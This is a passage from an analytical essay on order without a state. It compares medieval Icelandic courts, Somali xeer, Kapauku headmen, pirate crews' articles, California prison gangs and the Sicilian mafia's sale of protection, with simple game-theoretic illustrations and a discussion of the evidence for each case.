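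Both rely heavily on sagas. Most sagas about the early Commonwealth date from the thirteenth century or later. Their writers preferred prominent farmers and dramatic quarrels, so they were unlikely to include a dispute that two poor families settled quietly. The surviving law books, known as Grágás, are also from the thirteenth century and record what people were supposed to do. Gogłoza still thinks historians can reconstruct the legal system with reasonable accuracy. Archaeological evidence, which doesn't depend on either kind of text, supports him on inequality. A typical Viking Age longhouse had a floor area of about 40 to 80 square meters, while the largest known had 276.

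Icelanders had legislation and courts but no executive for some three centuries before they submitted to the king of Norway. Their history is strong evidence that such a system is possible, but much weaker evidence that private enforcement protects people who are of no use to anyone important.

### Somali elders and a New Guinea headman

Somali herders have customary law, called *xeer*, but no equivalent of the Althing. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis describes *xeer* in *A Pastoral Democracy* (1961). Men related through the male line agree to pay and receive compensation together, in groups of a few hundred to a few thousand. By convention, the compensation for a man's life is a hundred camels, and for a woman's, fifty. Elders settle disputes at assemblies open to all the men. A group can force its own members to accept a decision, but nobody can enforce one between groups, and a strong lineage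 may refuse to pay a weak one. Lewis did his fieldwork under British rule, so the system he observed operated alongside a state.

Leopold Pospisil, who excluded accepted revenge killings from his definition of feud, developed his ideas about law among the Kapauku of western New Guinea. He went there in the mid-1950s, when Dutch control was only beginning to reach them. Disputes went to a *tonowi*, a man who had become rich in pigs and shell money and was generous with loans. He had no police. People followed him because they were his relatives, owed him money or hoped to borrow some, and he persuaded them, sometimes by shouting and weeping. His penalties ranged from payment to beating and death, but the Kapauku particularly dreaded a public scolding.

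Pospisil counted a decision as law if it came from an authority whom people obeyed, was meant to apply to similar cases, stated what one party owed the other, and carried a sanction. By this test, law doesn't need a state, and a headman can change it. One headman, or tonowi, wanted to marry a distant cousin, which the rules treated as incest. He eloped with her, escaped punishment, and afterward declared such marriages lawful for everyone.

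| | Iceland | Somali *xeer* | Kapauku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes or changes rules | A council of chieftains | Men who agree to pay compensation together | Headmen, if people go along |
| Who decides disputes | Farmers sitting as judges, or arbitrators | Elders | A headman |
| Who enforces | The winner and his allies | The group, or the threat of fighting between groups | The headman's followers |
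| Choice of protector | Farmers chose, in principle | Mostly fixed by birth | Partly open, through loans and loyalty |

All three systems had public hearings, rules that people knew in advance, and payment as a common alternative to violence, but the payments worked differently. A Somali killer's relatives shared the payment, which gave them a reason to restrain him but also reduced what he personally had to pay. Friedman's remedy for weakness, selling one's claim to a stronger outsider, suits a society in which the claim belongs to one person. A Somali victim shared the right to compensation with his group, so he had little to sell, and a weak man's protection depended on how many relatives he had.

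The systems also differed in how far their law reached. Iceland had one law for the whole island, but Kapauku law ended at the edge of a political confederacy, and disputes with outsiders could lead to war. Somali groups could make agreements with one another, but they had no court above them.

Hadfield and Weingast's features appear unevenly in these societies. Pospisil found that Kapauku headmen often departed from the rules people recited to him, so people could not reliably predict a verdict from the rules alone. Neutral judges were even rarer. A Kapauku headman decided cases among his own relatives and debtors, Somali elders belonged to lineages that might have to pay, and chieftains picked Iceland's judges. Icelanders and Somalis partly made up for this by including people from both sides. Iceland drew lots for its courts and required 31 of 36 votes, so a chieftain could not easily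 win with only his own men. A Somali settlement between groups needed the consent of elders from each. These requirements could cause deadlock. In Iceland the Fifth Court could break it, but Somali groups that could not agree could only keep talking or fight.

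## Constitutions among pirates and prison gangs

Medieval Iceland had judges but nobody who could give orders. A ship's crew needs a commander in a fight because there is no time to vote on every maneuver. But the commander may use the crew's obedience to rob them afterward. A *constitution* here means a set of rules limiting what a leader may do to the people he leads. If no outsider will enforce those rules, keeping them must be in the leader's own interest.

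### Why a leader would accept limits

A trader can walk away from a partner who cheats him. Leeson and Suarez (2016) observe in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* that subjects can rarely leave a ruler this way, because emigrating is difficult or impossible. Prisoners and sailors in mid-ocean can't leave either. Their remaining threat is to rebel together, since a ruler may be stronger than any one group but weaker than all of them combined.

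Barry Weingast treats constitutional enforcement as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). A constitution is self-enforcing when the leader expects the people he rules to agree on what counts as a violation and to act together against it.

Suppose a captain holds back plunder worth 3 to each half of his crew. If both halves resist, they recover it at a cost of 1 each. A half that resists alone recovers nothing and loses another 6 when the captain punishes it. If each half expects the other to join in with probability *q*, resisting is worth 2*q* − 6(1 − *q*) more than doing nothing, so it resists only if *q* is at least three quarters. A rule that everyone has sworn to in public might produce that much confidence, which private grumbling won't, because each half then knows that the other has recognized the same violation.

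The captain can make it harder for the crew to coordinate by robbing one half and sharing the proceeds with the other. The favored half will then resist only if it expects to need the same help later, like the second buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model.

Leeson and Suarez draw three conditions from this line of research. The limits must be clear and public, the bargain must benefit both the ruler and the people who contract with him, and it must serve every group whose help a rebellion would need. They test these conditions on Magna Carta. King John disregarded the charter of 1215 within about 90 days, and civil war followed. That version had allowed twenty-five barons to seize his castles if he broke it, so he may have thought war was no worse than keeping his word. Later versions dropped the clause, and Leeson and Suarez find that the reissued charter met all three conditions.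 The test is not severe, since they knew which version had lasted.

The third condition protects only people whose help matters. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter of rights for England's small Jewish community, but few others had a stake in defending it, and in 1290 Edward I expelled the entire community.

### The captain and the quartermaster

Pirates are a cleaner test than kings, because they set up their governments from nothing and no court would enforce their agreements. In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), Peter Leeson studied the crews that worked the Atlantic and Indian Oceans between about 1690 and 1730. His main source is *A General History of the Pyrates*, published in London from 1724 under the name Captain Charles Johnson. He also used trial records, letters from colonial governors, and accounts by captives and by a surgeon who had sailed with the earlier buccaneers. In a sample of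 37 crews between 1716 and 1726, the average crew had about 80 men and some had more than 150, while a 200-ton merchant ship carried perhaps 15.

Merchant captains had nearly absolute power over their sailors. Leeson's explanation is that the ships' owners were merchants who stayed on land and needed someone aboard to stop the crew from loafing or stealing the cargo. They gave the captain authority over food, wages and discipline, and the law backed him. Some captains used it to cut rations, dock pay and beat men they disliked. A crew that overthrew such a captain could hang for it at home, even if everyone aboard had taken part.

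Pirates had stolen their ship, so they had no absent owner to satisfy. They still needed a commander, but they could choose him themselves and divide his powers:

- **The captain** had absolute command when the crew was fighting, chasing or being chased. At other times the majority could overrule him.
- **The quartermaster** handed out food, selected and divided the plunder, judged quarrels and carried out minor punishments. These were the powers that merchant captains most often abused.

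The crew elected both the captain and the quartermaster and could remove either. In November 1718, Captain Charles Vane refused to attack a French warship. Most of his crew wanted to fight, but the captain was in command during a chase, so they obeyed and sailed away. The next day they put his conduct to a vote, branded him a coward and replaced him with the quartermaster, Jack Rackham. They sent Vane off in a small sloop with his supporters and some provisions and ammunition.

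Crews coordinated largely by voting. A sailor who is tired of his captain can't easily learn how many others would join him in opposing the captain, because asking is dangerous. After a vote, both he and the captain know. When everyone is armed, the count is also a fair prediction of who would win a fight. No owner, court or navy would put Vane back in command, so he had little to gain by resisting.

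Limits on a captain's power could also help him recruit. He needed volunteers, and experienced sailors had more reason to believe his promise of a fair share if they could remove him for breaking it.

### One crew's articles

Crews wrote down their rules as *articles*, which each man signed or swore to. The most complete set comes from the crew of Bartholomew Roberts, a Welsh sailor whom pirates captured in 1719 and elected captain about six weeks later. That same year his lieutenant, Walter Kennedy, sailed away with a ship and a rich prize. According to Johnson, the crew drew up the articles in response, and excluded Irishmen because Kennedy was Irish. This fits Weingast's argument in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) that constitutions often arise from crises.

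| Subject | Rule in Roberts's crew |
|---|---|
| Decisions | One vote each on important matters |
| Food and drink | An equal claim for everyone, unless the crew voted to ration |
| Plunder | Two shares for the captain and the quartermaster, one and a half for the master, boatswain and gunner, one and a quarter for other officers |
| Injury | 800 dollars from the common fund for a lost limb, and less for smaller wounds |
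| Stealing from the company | Marooning, for anything worth a dollar or more |
| Stealing from a crewmate | Slit ears and nose, then abandonment on an inhabited but harsh shore |
| Quarrels | No blows on board, and duels on land |
| Gambling | No cards or dice for money |
| Nights | Lights out at eight, with later drinking on the open deck |
| Weapons | Each man to keep his own clean and ready |
| Battle | Death or marooning for leaving the ship or one's post |
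| Women and boys | None aboard, and death for bringing a woman to sea in disguise |
| Breaking up | No talk of it until each man had £1,000 |
| Musicians | Sundays off |

Suppose an ordinary sailor gets one share, and a crew of 80 men, including four minor officers, has 84.5 shares in total. A prize worth £8,450 then brings £100 to an ordinary sailor and £200 to the captain. This small difference in pay gives men less reason to fight over the captaincy, but it also makes loss of office a weak punishment, because a demoted captain loses only £100 a prize. If he could steal £1,000, he would have to expect more than ten such prizes before demotion alone deterred him, but marooning made the penalty severe enough.

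The injury payment gave men less reason to hang back in a fight. The whole crew gained from boarding a ship, but each man would rather let somebody else go first. The payment of 800 Spanish dollars was worth about £180, at least five years' pay for an ordinary merchant sailor, so a pirate who lost a leg did not have to beg. The rules on gambling and striking one another kept private disputes from splitting the crew. If two men could not settle a quarrel, the quartermaster took them ashore, where they fired pistols at each other and, if both missed, fought with cutlasses until one drew blood.

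The rule against breaking up matters because cooperation tends to unravel when people can foresee the last round. A merchant sailor earned roughly £15 to £33 a year, so £1,000 was at least thirty years' wages. By setting the goal so high, the crew made the end of the partnership too distant to foresee.

### How far the pirate evidence goes

Nobody has established who Johnson was, and his second volume describes a pirate utopia founded by a Captain Misson, whom historians regard as invented. His text of Roberts's articles is secondhand. He writes that the pirates threw the original overboard and that he pieced the rules together from what they later told people. He suspected that they had withheld the worst parts.

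Other sources support the main points. In 1723 a Boston newspaper printed articles from Edward Low's crew that closely resemble those Johnson gives for George Lowther, with whom Low had sailed. William Snelgrave, a slave-ship captain whom pirates captured off Sierra Leone in 1719, described a quartermaster who oversaw general affairs and often overruled the captain. The offices and articles were therefore real, but it is much harder to know how faithfully crews followed the articles.

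One episode in Johnson's own book is awkward for Leeson's account. Roberts killed a drunken crewman who had insulted him. When the dead man's friend Jones cursed him for it, Roberts ran him through with a sword, and the wounded Jones threw the captain over a gun and beat him. The crew decided they had to uphold the dignity of the captain's office and sentenced Jones to two lashes from every man aboard. Roberts kept his command, and Jones and others later deserted with one of the company's ships. The rule against striking one another did not restrain the captain, because the majority did not want to lose him. Weingast's theory can accommodate this, since limits hold only when people act together, but the episode suggests that a successful captain could get away with a good deal.

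The surviving records may also make the system look more effective than it was. Crews that quarreled and broke up in their first month took few ships and left few records, so the famous crews may have been unusually well run. However, pirates about to be captured had a strong reason to destroy their articles, which could be used as evidence to hang them. Historians can't determine how many crews had good rules and failed anyway.

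Small crews made self-government easier. Eighty men on one deck could see who had taken what, and everyone could hear an accusation. Most crews lasted only a few years, and when they split, the losing side could sail off in a captured ship. Removing a leader is less likely to end in war if his supporters can leave. Pirates never had to govern a town for a generation, with children to raise and land to divide.

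The articles did not cover the people the crew robbed. Snelgrave thought that Thomas Cocklyn's men had elected him partly for his brutality, after a captain they considered too gentlemanly. In January 1722 Roberts's men set fire to a slave ship at Whydah, in West Africa, because its captain refused to pay a ransom. Johnson reports that about eighty enslaved Africans were still aboard, chained in pairs, and that they burned to death or were killed by sharks. Peace on board made things worse for outsiders, because it made the crew better at fighting them.

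The Royal Navy caught Roberts a month later and killed him in battle, and a court in West Africa hanged 52 of his men. Britain had also offered pardons, sent a governor to drive pirates out of the Bahamas, and punished merchants who traded with them. The historian Marcus Rediker estimates that the authorities executed at least 400 Anglo-American pirates between 1716 and 1726, and that fewer than 200 remained active by the end of that period. Outside force destroyed the crews, so their disappearance isn't evidence that their constitutions had failed, but it also prevented anyone from seeing how those constitutions would have worked over a longer period.

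### From the convict code to the gang

Unlike pirate crews, prisoners can't vote to go somewhere else, and California's prisons have lasted far longer than any crew. David Skarbek, a political economist, describes how inmates there moved from relying on unwritten norms to forming formal organizations. Under the "convict code" of the 1940s and 1950s, a man was expected not to inform on other prisoners, to pay his debts and to mind his own business. Those who broke the code lost the respect of other prisoners, who might then attack them or refuse to help them. According to the Cato Institute's review of Skarbek's book *The Social Order of the Underworld*, this was enough to control a fairly small and homogeneous population.

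Skarbek's *Prison Gangs, Norms, and Organizations* identifies three changes that undermined the code: the inmate population grew, prisons became more crowded, and fewer newcomers had served time before. Reputations are harder to track in a large population, and first-time prisoners have no reputation and know little about the rules. Skarbek explains that officials could not replace the code because they can't supply all the governance that so many inmates want and won't enforce drug deals.

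The Mexican Mafia began in 1957 in a California institution for young offenders, and several rivals formed over the next two decades. These gangs brought back collective liability. A new arrival joins a group, usually based on his race and where he comes from. Suppose he buys heroin on credit from another group's dealer and can't pay. The dealer can take the debt to the man's group, so he doesn't need to know anything else about him. The group's leaders can pay the debt, make the man work it off, beat him or hand him over. If they do nothing, other groups stop giving the group's members credit, and a fight may follow. Here an organization carries out the in-group policing that Fearon and Laitin described.

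Some gangs have written constitutions. Leeson and Skarbek's *Criminal Constitutions* (2010) compares pirate articles with the constitution of Nuestra Familia, a gang of mostly northern California Hispanics. The gang was ranked into a general, captains and ordinary soldiers. The captains could remove the general, but only if they all agreed. This was a much weaker check than a majority vote of a pirate crew, because the general needed to keep only one captain on his side. Ordinary members had no vote and could not safely leave. The written rules did more to make members answerable to their leaders than to make leaders answerable to members.

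### Comparing prison systems

California alone cannot show that population size was responsible, so Skarbek (2016), in *Covenants without the Sword?*, compared prisons in several countries. In his theory, inmates create their own institutions when official governance falls short, and the population's size and make-up determine which kind. Smaller populations can rely on decentralized sanctions such as ostracism, while larger and more diverse ones need centralized bodies such as gangs.

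*Covenants without the Sword?* covers prisons in Brazil, Bolivia, England and Scandinavia, and men's and women's prisons in California. Scandinavian prisons have enough staff and resources that inmates have little to organize for themselves. At San Pedro prison in La Paz, Bolivia, guards largely stay outside the walls, and inmates buy and sell cells, run shops and elect representatives to settle disputes. Democratic Audit's *When inmates make the rules (and enforce them)* (2017) describes thriving prisoner associations based on democratic principles, so gangs are not the only alternative to official control.

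English inmates get less from officials than Scandinavians do, but they live in smaller prisons and often know people from the same towns, so reputation still helps keep order. California's male and female prisoners make the closest comparison because they live under the same state government. The women are far fewer and have relied on informal norms and close personal ties rather than on powerful gangs. In Asterisk's interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek adds that South Carolina's smaller prison system has no dominant gangs like California's and resembles California under the old convict code.

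These comparisons are suggestive, but the cases differ in more than size. Women commit less violence than men almost everywhere, and Skarbek himself observes that the smaller systems are less racially segregated. The timing is also a problem, because the main gangs existed well before most of the growth in California's prison population, which rose from about 24,000 in 1980 to more than 170,000 in 2006. Earlier growth may have been enough to break the code, and the later boom may explain why the gangs became so powerful, but the theory gives no threshold that could settle this.

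It is also unclear how much the gangs reduced violence. The homicide rate in American state prisons fell from 54 per 100,000 inmates in 1980 to 4 in 2002, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Gangs were spreading during those years, and they had a reason to prevent riots, since a lockdown stops the drug trade. But the national figure includes states where gangs were weak, and prisons also changed how they housed and supervised violent men. In California, the gangs did much of the killing in the 1970s, when the Mexican Mafia and Nuestra Familia were at war.

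In *Prison Gangs, Norms, and Organizations*, Skarbek concludes that once a group can deter predators, it preys on others. An inmate may need a gang's protection mainly because other gangs exist, which makes it hard to separate the order gangs provide from the danger they create.

A gang that controls a prison can also influence people outside it. Drug dealers who expect to serve time have reason to pay a gang that could hurt or protect them in prison. *Counterproductive punishment* (Lessing 2017) describes prison gangs that have organized dealers and neighborhood gangs from Los Angeles to Brazil. The most powerful impose their own order on large poor districts and use mass violence to force concessions from governments. This sometimes reduces crime, but it can undermine the state's authority. Lessing argues that long sentences and mass arrests may strengthen such gangs, because they give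 more people on the street reason to fear what a gang could do to them in prison.

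## Mafias as sellers of protection

Unlike a prison gang, which answers mainly for its own members, a mafia also sells protection to outsiders, such as a landowner whose cattle keep disappearing or a trader who expects his supplier to cheat him. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that this trade defines the mafia, which he describes as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. Much of his evidence comes from the confessions of eight mafiosi, which Giovanni Falcone and other Sicilian judges obtained in the 1980s. A mafioso talking to a judge has some reason to present himself as a keeper of order rather than a thief, so the confessions need support from other sources.

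Gambetta holds that the product mafiosi sell is protection. They also deal in drugs and own legal businesses, but in his view neither makes them mafiosi. He calls violence "a means, not an end" in his book, as quoted in Mises Daily's *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?* His broad use of "protection" includes keeping thieves away from a paying client, making a supplier deal honestly, and warning a competitor not to underbid the client.

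The mafia consists of many separate firms that share a brand name and sometimes act as a cartel. Gambetta denies that it is a state or even a legal system. The firms often break their own norms, and what a client pays depends on his wealth and on the seller's whims. Gambetta wrote in Paolozzi (1992), *spa, affari impuniti*, that Cosa Nostra has no citizens, only clients at most. Iceland's chieftains sold their support too, but a farmer there, unlike a mafia's client, could appeal to published rules and a court.

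### A horse, a buyer and a guarantor

Gambetta (2000), in *Mafia*, explains the sale of protection through the complaint of a Neapolitan coachman in 1863. The coachman had bought a horse that slipped on slopes, was scared of bells and had just crashed into a flock of sheep. He said that a *camorrista*, a member of Naples's counterpart to the mafia, would have saved him from the purchase, but the *camorrista* was now in jail. Before that, the *camorrista* had controlled the horse market, where he checked sales and took a tip from both buyer and seller.

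The seller of a horse knows its faults and the buyer doesn't. Suppose half the horses are sound. A sound horse is worth 100 to a buyer and 70 to its owner, and a bad one is worth 20 to a buyer and 10 to its owner. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60, the average of 100 and 20. No owner will sell a sound horse for that, so only bad horses are offered, and buyers who realize this will pay no more than 20.

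A guarantor can make the trade possible if he can recognize a sound horse and no seller dares to deceive him. If a sound horse sells for 85 and each side tips him 5, then the buyer, the seller and the guarantor each gain 10. The trade works even though the buyer still has no reason to trust the seller, as long as he believes that the seller is afraid of the guarantor.

The seller's tip may pay for more than this belief. If several sellers look equally dishonest, the guarantor decides which of them gets the customer, and a seller will pay extra for that. Gambetta asks why the guarantor doesn't vouch for every honest seller and collect from them all. One reason is that sellers could benefit from the market's good reputation without paying him. He also couldn't check every sale, and a single bad horse sold under his guarantee would damage his reputation. Worst of all, buyers might start to trust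 the sellers themselves and stop asking for his protection.

Unlike the judge in the model of the Champagne fairs, who sold information about any trader to anyone who paid, the mafioso guarantees particular deals for particular people. A seller he has not chosen gains little by offering better horses and does better to find a mafioso of his own or become one.

### Why distrust pays

The coachman also had reason to miss his protector because the year before, the same man had helped him sell a blind horse as a good one. Perhaps the buyer was a stranger who would never come back and wasn't worth protecting. Gambetta also suggests a subtler motive, to remind everyone what happens to people who buy without protection.

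That reading of one old anecdote is speculative, but protectors do have the incentive it assumes. In the example, a buyer who pays for a sound horse and gets a bad one loses 80. He will pay up to 40 for a guarantee if he expects sellers to cheat him half the time, but only up to 4 if he expects it one time in twenty. A protector therefore loses income as people learn to trust each other, and benefits from an occasional fraud.

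It makes sense for each buyer to pay, given how the others behave, and together they keep the guarantor in business even if none of them wants that result. Emigration has a similar effect, because people who can't stand the mafia are more likely to leave Sicily, and those who stay are on average more willing to tolerate it. Gambetta blames this combination for high murder rates, poor goods, little innovation and the loss of talented people.

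His argument explains how the mafia could last for more than a century without assuming that Sicilians are irrational. It is harder to show that the mafia caused much of the distrust. By his own account, distrust goes back to Spanish rule, long before anyone wrote of a mafia, and might have lasted without one.

The harm is also hard to measure. In the 2012 version of *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Dimico and colleagues cite an estimate that the revenue of mafia-related business equals almost 12 percent of Italy's GDP. This figure is a poor measure of the damage. Revenue counts everything customers paid, whereas GDP counts only the value each business adds, and neither shows what Italians would have produced without the mafia.

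### What a protector needs

A guarantor has to be able to punish people, but he would rather not do it often, because violence is risky and expensive and may start a war. Many mafiosi began their careers with violent acts and afterward lived on the reputation. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner whose 1876 study of Sicily Gambetta follows closely, wrote *basta la fama*, "fame is enough". Mafiosi even became known for speaking curtly and playing down their power, in a place where most people spoke colorfully.

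*Omertà*, the code of silence, makes killing less risky because witnesses tell the authorities nothing. Fear of killers also keeps witnesses quiet, and Gambetta thinks it is impossible to tell whether they are following the code or are just afraid. But too much violence can lead people to talk. The mafioso Tommaso Buscetta decided to confess after his enemies had murdered half his family, and his testimony helped to put nearly 500 suspects on trial in Palermo.

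A protector also needs information, such as whether a horse for sale is blind or who stole the cattle, and thieves know the most about other thieves. Oriana Bandiera's *Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (2002) describes how the rulers of early nineteenth-century Sicily staffed their rural police largely with former bandits and other criminals because they had good local information. The skills that made these men useful as protectors also made them dangerous to their clients, and many colluded with their old colleagues. Landowners hired guards from the same circles, and a parliamentary report of 1876 complained that the landowners had created a career for the most daring criminals.

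### Where protection becomes extortion

Protection differs from extortion in who would do the harm, and some cases are easy to classify. The coachman was buying protection, because the danger came from horse dealers. A Dr. Galati, who owned a lemon grove just outside Palermo, faced extortion. He wrote in 1872 that a "man of honor" was using more and more violence to make him sell the grove.

Cattle theft is harder to classify. Pavlov and Sardell (2021), in *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, report from earlier research that mafiosi sometimes let bandits work unpunished for a share of the loot, and that rustlers could hardly have operated without help from the local mafia. It makes more sense to count a landowner's payments to keep his herd as extortion, since his protector controls the danger, although he is literally buying protection from a different person, the thief.

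Removing a protector could easily make people less safe at first and safer in the end. After the coachman's protector disappeared, a dealer promptly cheated the coachman, but we can infer little from that one purchase about what the horse market would have looked like ten years later if traders had found another way to trust each other.

In the most troubling case, from Bandiera's study, nobody threatens the client and he gets exactly what he pays for, but guarding his estate diverts thieves to someone else's. Suppose bandits will steal a total of 10 a year from two landowners, a guard costs 4, and guards only divert the bandits to the other estate.

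| | Neighbor has no guard | Neighbor has a guard |
|---|---|---|
| **You have no guard** | You lose 5 on average | You lose 10 |
| **You have a guard** | You lose 4, all of it the fee | You lose 9: the fee, and 5 on average to bandits |

The landowners are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both pay for protection, and each loses 9 a year instead of the 5 he would lose if neither paid. The protector could raise his fee to almost 5 without losing either client, and each landowner would then lose almost 10.

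Real guards presumably stopped some thefts altogether, so the example is exaggerated. Bandiera's own model is less extreme but has the same structure, and in it the mafia chooses not to protect everybody fully even when protection costs little to provide. The guard threatens nobody, so he is selling protection rather than practising extortion. But his clients' willingness to pay is not evidence that he makes landowners as a group any safer.

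Protection against competitors raises the same difficulty in a legal market. A builder who pays a mafioso to scare off lower bidders gets real value for his money, but his rivals lose contracts and his customers pay higher prices.

Franchetti thought that in most cases nobody could distinguish extortion from protection, because the payment that saves a man from criminals' hostility may also win him their friendship. He was right about how clients experience the payment. But the source of the danger, and where it goes after the client pays, matter more for judging whether private protection produces order.

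### Land, lemons and sulphur

Until 1812, Sicily's barons kept private armies to guard their fields and police the peasants. The end of feudalism and later land reforms raised the number of large landowners from about 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. The whole island usually had fewer than 350 police. Franchetti and Gambetta both emphasize the supply of protectors created by the end of feudalism, since the barons' former guards could now work for anyone.

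Bandiera adds a demand-side explanation. When land is divided among more owners, more of them compete for protection, and the mafia earns more from guarding the same fields. She tested this with an 1881 parliamentary survey covering 70 towns. The mafia was more likely to be active where land was more divided, and it was also more active there. She says the data do not allow a rigorous test.

Dimico, Isopi and Olsson (2017), in *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, emphasize the role of citrus fruit. Demand grew after the naval surgeon James Lind showed that citrus cured scurvy, and the British navy began to issue lemon juice in 1795. Between 1837 and 1850, exports of lemon juice from Messina rose from 740 barrels to more than 20,000. The mayor of one Sicilian town reported that a thousand lemon plants cost 2,000 lire a year and brought a profit of 14,000, whereas a thousand grape plants brought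 50. Lemons were also easy to steal, because a thief could pick several hundred in one night. When a grower and a broker reached a deal, they placed a fruit on top of the gate to show that the mafia was protecting the grove.

To test the idea, Dimico and colleagues used the original replies to the same parliamentary inquiry, which had asked local judges to name the most common form of crime in their districts and its causes. In 51 of 143 towns, the judge's answer pointed to the mafia. Towns that grew citrus were about 20 percentage points more likely to be among them, after allowing for other crops, large plantations and land policy.

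Towns that grew citrus might have had something else that attracted the mafia. To deal with this, Dimico and colleagues used the length of the frost-free season to predict which towns grew citrus, since a few minutes near freezing can kill the fruit. The estimated effect rose to 54 points. This method works only if frost affects the mafia through citrus alone, which is doubtful, because towns without frost tend to be near the coast, where there was also more trade to protect or prey on. The judges' answers are also a crude measure, because a town where the mafia was strong but theft was more common could count as having no mafia.

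Sulphur was another valuable export. Paolo Buonanno, Ruben Durante, Giovanni Prarolo and colleagues (2015) found a strong association between sulphur production and mafia activity in 1900, using a map drawn by a Palermo police officer, Antonino Cutrera. Dimico and colleagues object that the mafia had spread by then, so the map reflects its later growth more than its origins. They find no robust effect of sulphur in the earlier data. But twelve of the seventeen towns they cover in the province of Girgenti had sulphur mines, and few towns elsewhere did. The mafia was also most widespread in Girgenti, where it was present in fourteen of the seventeen towns, so it is hard to separate the effect of sulphur from anything else peculiar to that province.

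The studies disagree more sharply about land. Bandiera links the mafia to divided land. In the larger sample, which includes the east of the island, towns with big plantations were about 25 percentage points more likely to have a mafia. The actual degree of land division made no significant difference, but the mayor's opinion of whether the reforms had succeeded in spreading ownership did. Dimico and colleagues suggest that the reforms may have encouraged the mafia by making the barons' armed guards available for hire, which is closer to Franchetti's explanation than to Bandiera's. In 2012 they contrasted their result with the work on land reform, but by 2017 they thought that citrus complemented land and sulphur as explanations, which seems the better reading. All three studies are consistent with mafias emerging where the state was weak and some people had property worth stealing.

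None of them shows that the mafia was selling protection, because extortionists also go where the money is. A map of lemon groves and mafiosi would look much the same if every payment had been extorted. Other findings are more direct evidence. Pavlov and Sardell cite research finding that banditry was less common where the mafia was active, and interviews in which small businesses in Russia described the mafia there as a substitute for police and courts. Bandiera reports that over twenty-five years the yakuza, Japan's organized criminals, had more members when people filed fewer civil lawsuits. These findings suggest that mafias supply something like law enforcement, but they don't show what share of the payments was for that.

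### How protectors avoid fighting one another

When clients of two different mafiosi have a dispute, people will stop paying for a mafioso's guarantee if he backs down, but if neither does, the two may have to fight. Mafiosi can avoid many such disputes by dividing territory so that everyone in a neighborhood has the same protector.

Criminals who divide territory among themselves form a cartel, and each member gains by cheating on the agreement. In *Organizing Crime*, Leeson and Rogers ask how criminals enforce such agreements. They can use violence, which legal firms can't easily do. But a mistaken killing can't be reversed the way a mistaken fine can, and it can start a feud that destroys the cartel.

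Leeson and Rogers argue that mafia members give up the right to punish one another and leave it to a single boss. This reduces the number of people who can start a war by mistake and makes agreements between territories simpler. If two neighborhoods have a hundred independent racketeers each, two hundred people have to agree on a boundary, but only two have to if each neighborhood has a boss. The bosses can then set up an authority above themselves. Leeson and Rogers argue that pirates did without such a hierarchy because they gained less from keeping competitors out.

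Sicilian mafia families have had their own territories, and in the later twentieth century the bosses of groups of families sat on a Commission. Gambetta compares the mafia to a confederation of local governments that are not always at peace. In the period he describes, no family had subdued all the others, and the mafia had always recovered from its internal wars.

The theory explains why racketeers would want a boss better than it explains why they could trust one. Leeson and Rogers acknowledge that a boss may rob his own men, as pirates feared a captain would. The Commission had the same weakness, and it did not stop one faction, the Corleonesi, from seizing control in the early 1980s.

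### Drug territories in Merseyside

Criminals can also divide territory without a council or a boss above them. *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets* (Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues, 2025) examines 134 organized crime groups in Merseyside, the English county that includes Liverpool. These groups divided up drug markets rather than selling protection, but they also had to keep rivals out without being able to call the police.

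The data cover 106,610 incidents between January 2015 and April 2018, each with at least one identified offender, in 180 areas of about 8,000 people each. They include 626 cases of serious violence that involved a member of one of the groups. Campana and colleagues used the number of recorded drug crimes to estimate how lucrative each area was. They measured a group's control of an area by how many days passed in which only its members committed gang-related crimes there, and called this period a streak.

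Violence was highest in the most lucrative areas, where many groups were active and streaks were short. In areas of middling value, streaks were longer and there was little violence. This suggests that groups fight over the best markets but leave each other's second-best markets alone.

Campana and colleagues built a model to explain why. Each group comes into the city from time to time and looks for a place to sell. If another group is already there, the newcomer loses from the clash and has to move on. Suppose the best area is worth 10, a group's usual area is worth 6, and a clash reduces the newcomer's payoff by 3. If the best area is occupied with probability *p*, trying it first is worth 10(1 − *p*) + (6 − 3)*p* = 10 − 7*p*, which is more than 6 when *p* is below four sevenths. When groups are active nearly all the time, the best area is almost always occupied, so the others keep to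 their own areas. If they are active less often, trying the best area is worthwhile, and two groups sometimes meet there.

The model implies that arrests that make gangs less active could increase fighting in the richest markets, and that police who respond only to violence may overlook the quiet areas that a single gang controls.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Campana and colleagues state that their findings are descriptive and do not establish causation. Recorded drug crimes reflect where the police look as well as where the money is. A busy area also gives a rival more chances to appear in the records and end a streak, even if one group dominates the trade. The pattern is still a good reason not to treat low violence as a sign that nobody is in charge.

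### Oaths and votes

A theory of the mafia as a business has trouble explaining why the mafia treats its members so unlike employees. Leeson and Rogers quote the mafioso Antonio Calderone, who learned at his initiation that a man enters Cosa Nostra with blood and can leave it only by dying. Mafiosi call themselves men of honor and take pride in settling their affairs without the law. Gambetta's essay lists shared values and personal ties, along with force and mutual interest, among the reasons people cooperate with the mafia. But he sets values and ties aside for lack of space and says that force and interest are enough to explain the cooperation.

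That may be true for clients. It is less convincing for members, because a man who expects to make money by betraying his partners is a poor choice for a secret organization. An oath and a sense of brotherhood could make him more reliable, and they would help explain why the mafia survives when business is bad. A defender of Gambetta can reply that the rituals exist because they help the business. The weakness of this reply is that it is hard to refute, since almost any custom could count as useful to somebody.

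The picture of a firm filling in for an absent state also leaves out politics, which is a more serious omission. Gambetta himself describes how Italian politicians needed votes that mafiosi could deliver, and so were often tempted to come to terms with them. The Fascist regime did not need those votes, and it partly suppressed the mafia. The state's weakness in Sicily was therefore partly a result of politics, since some politicians had a reason to keep the state weak where their supporters wanted it weak. The mafia's power over voters also depended on elections, which only a state could hold.

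### Would legal protectors behave better?

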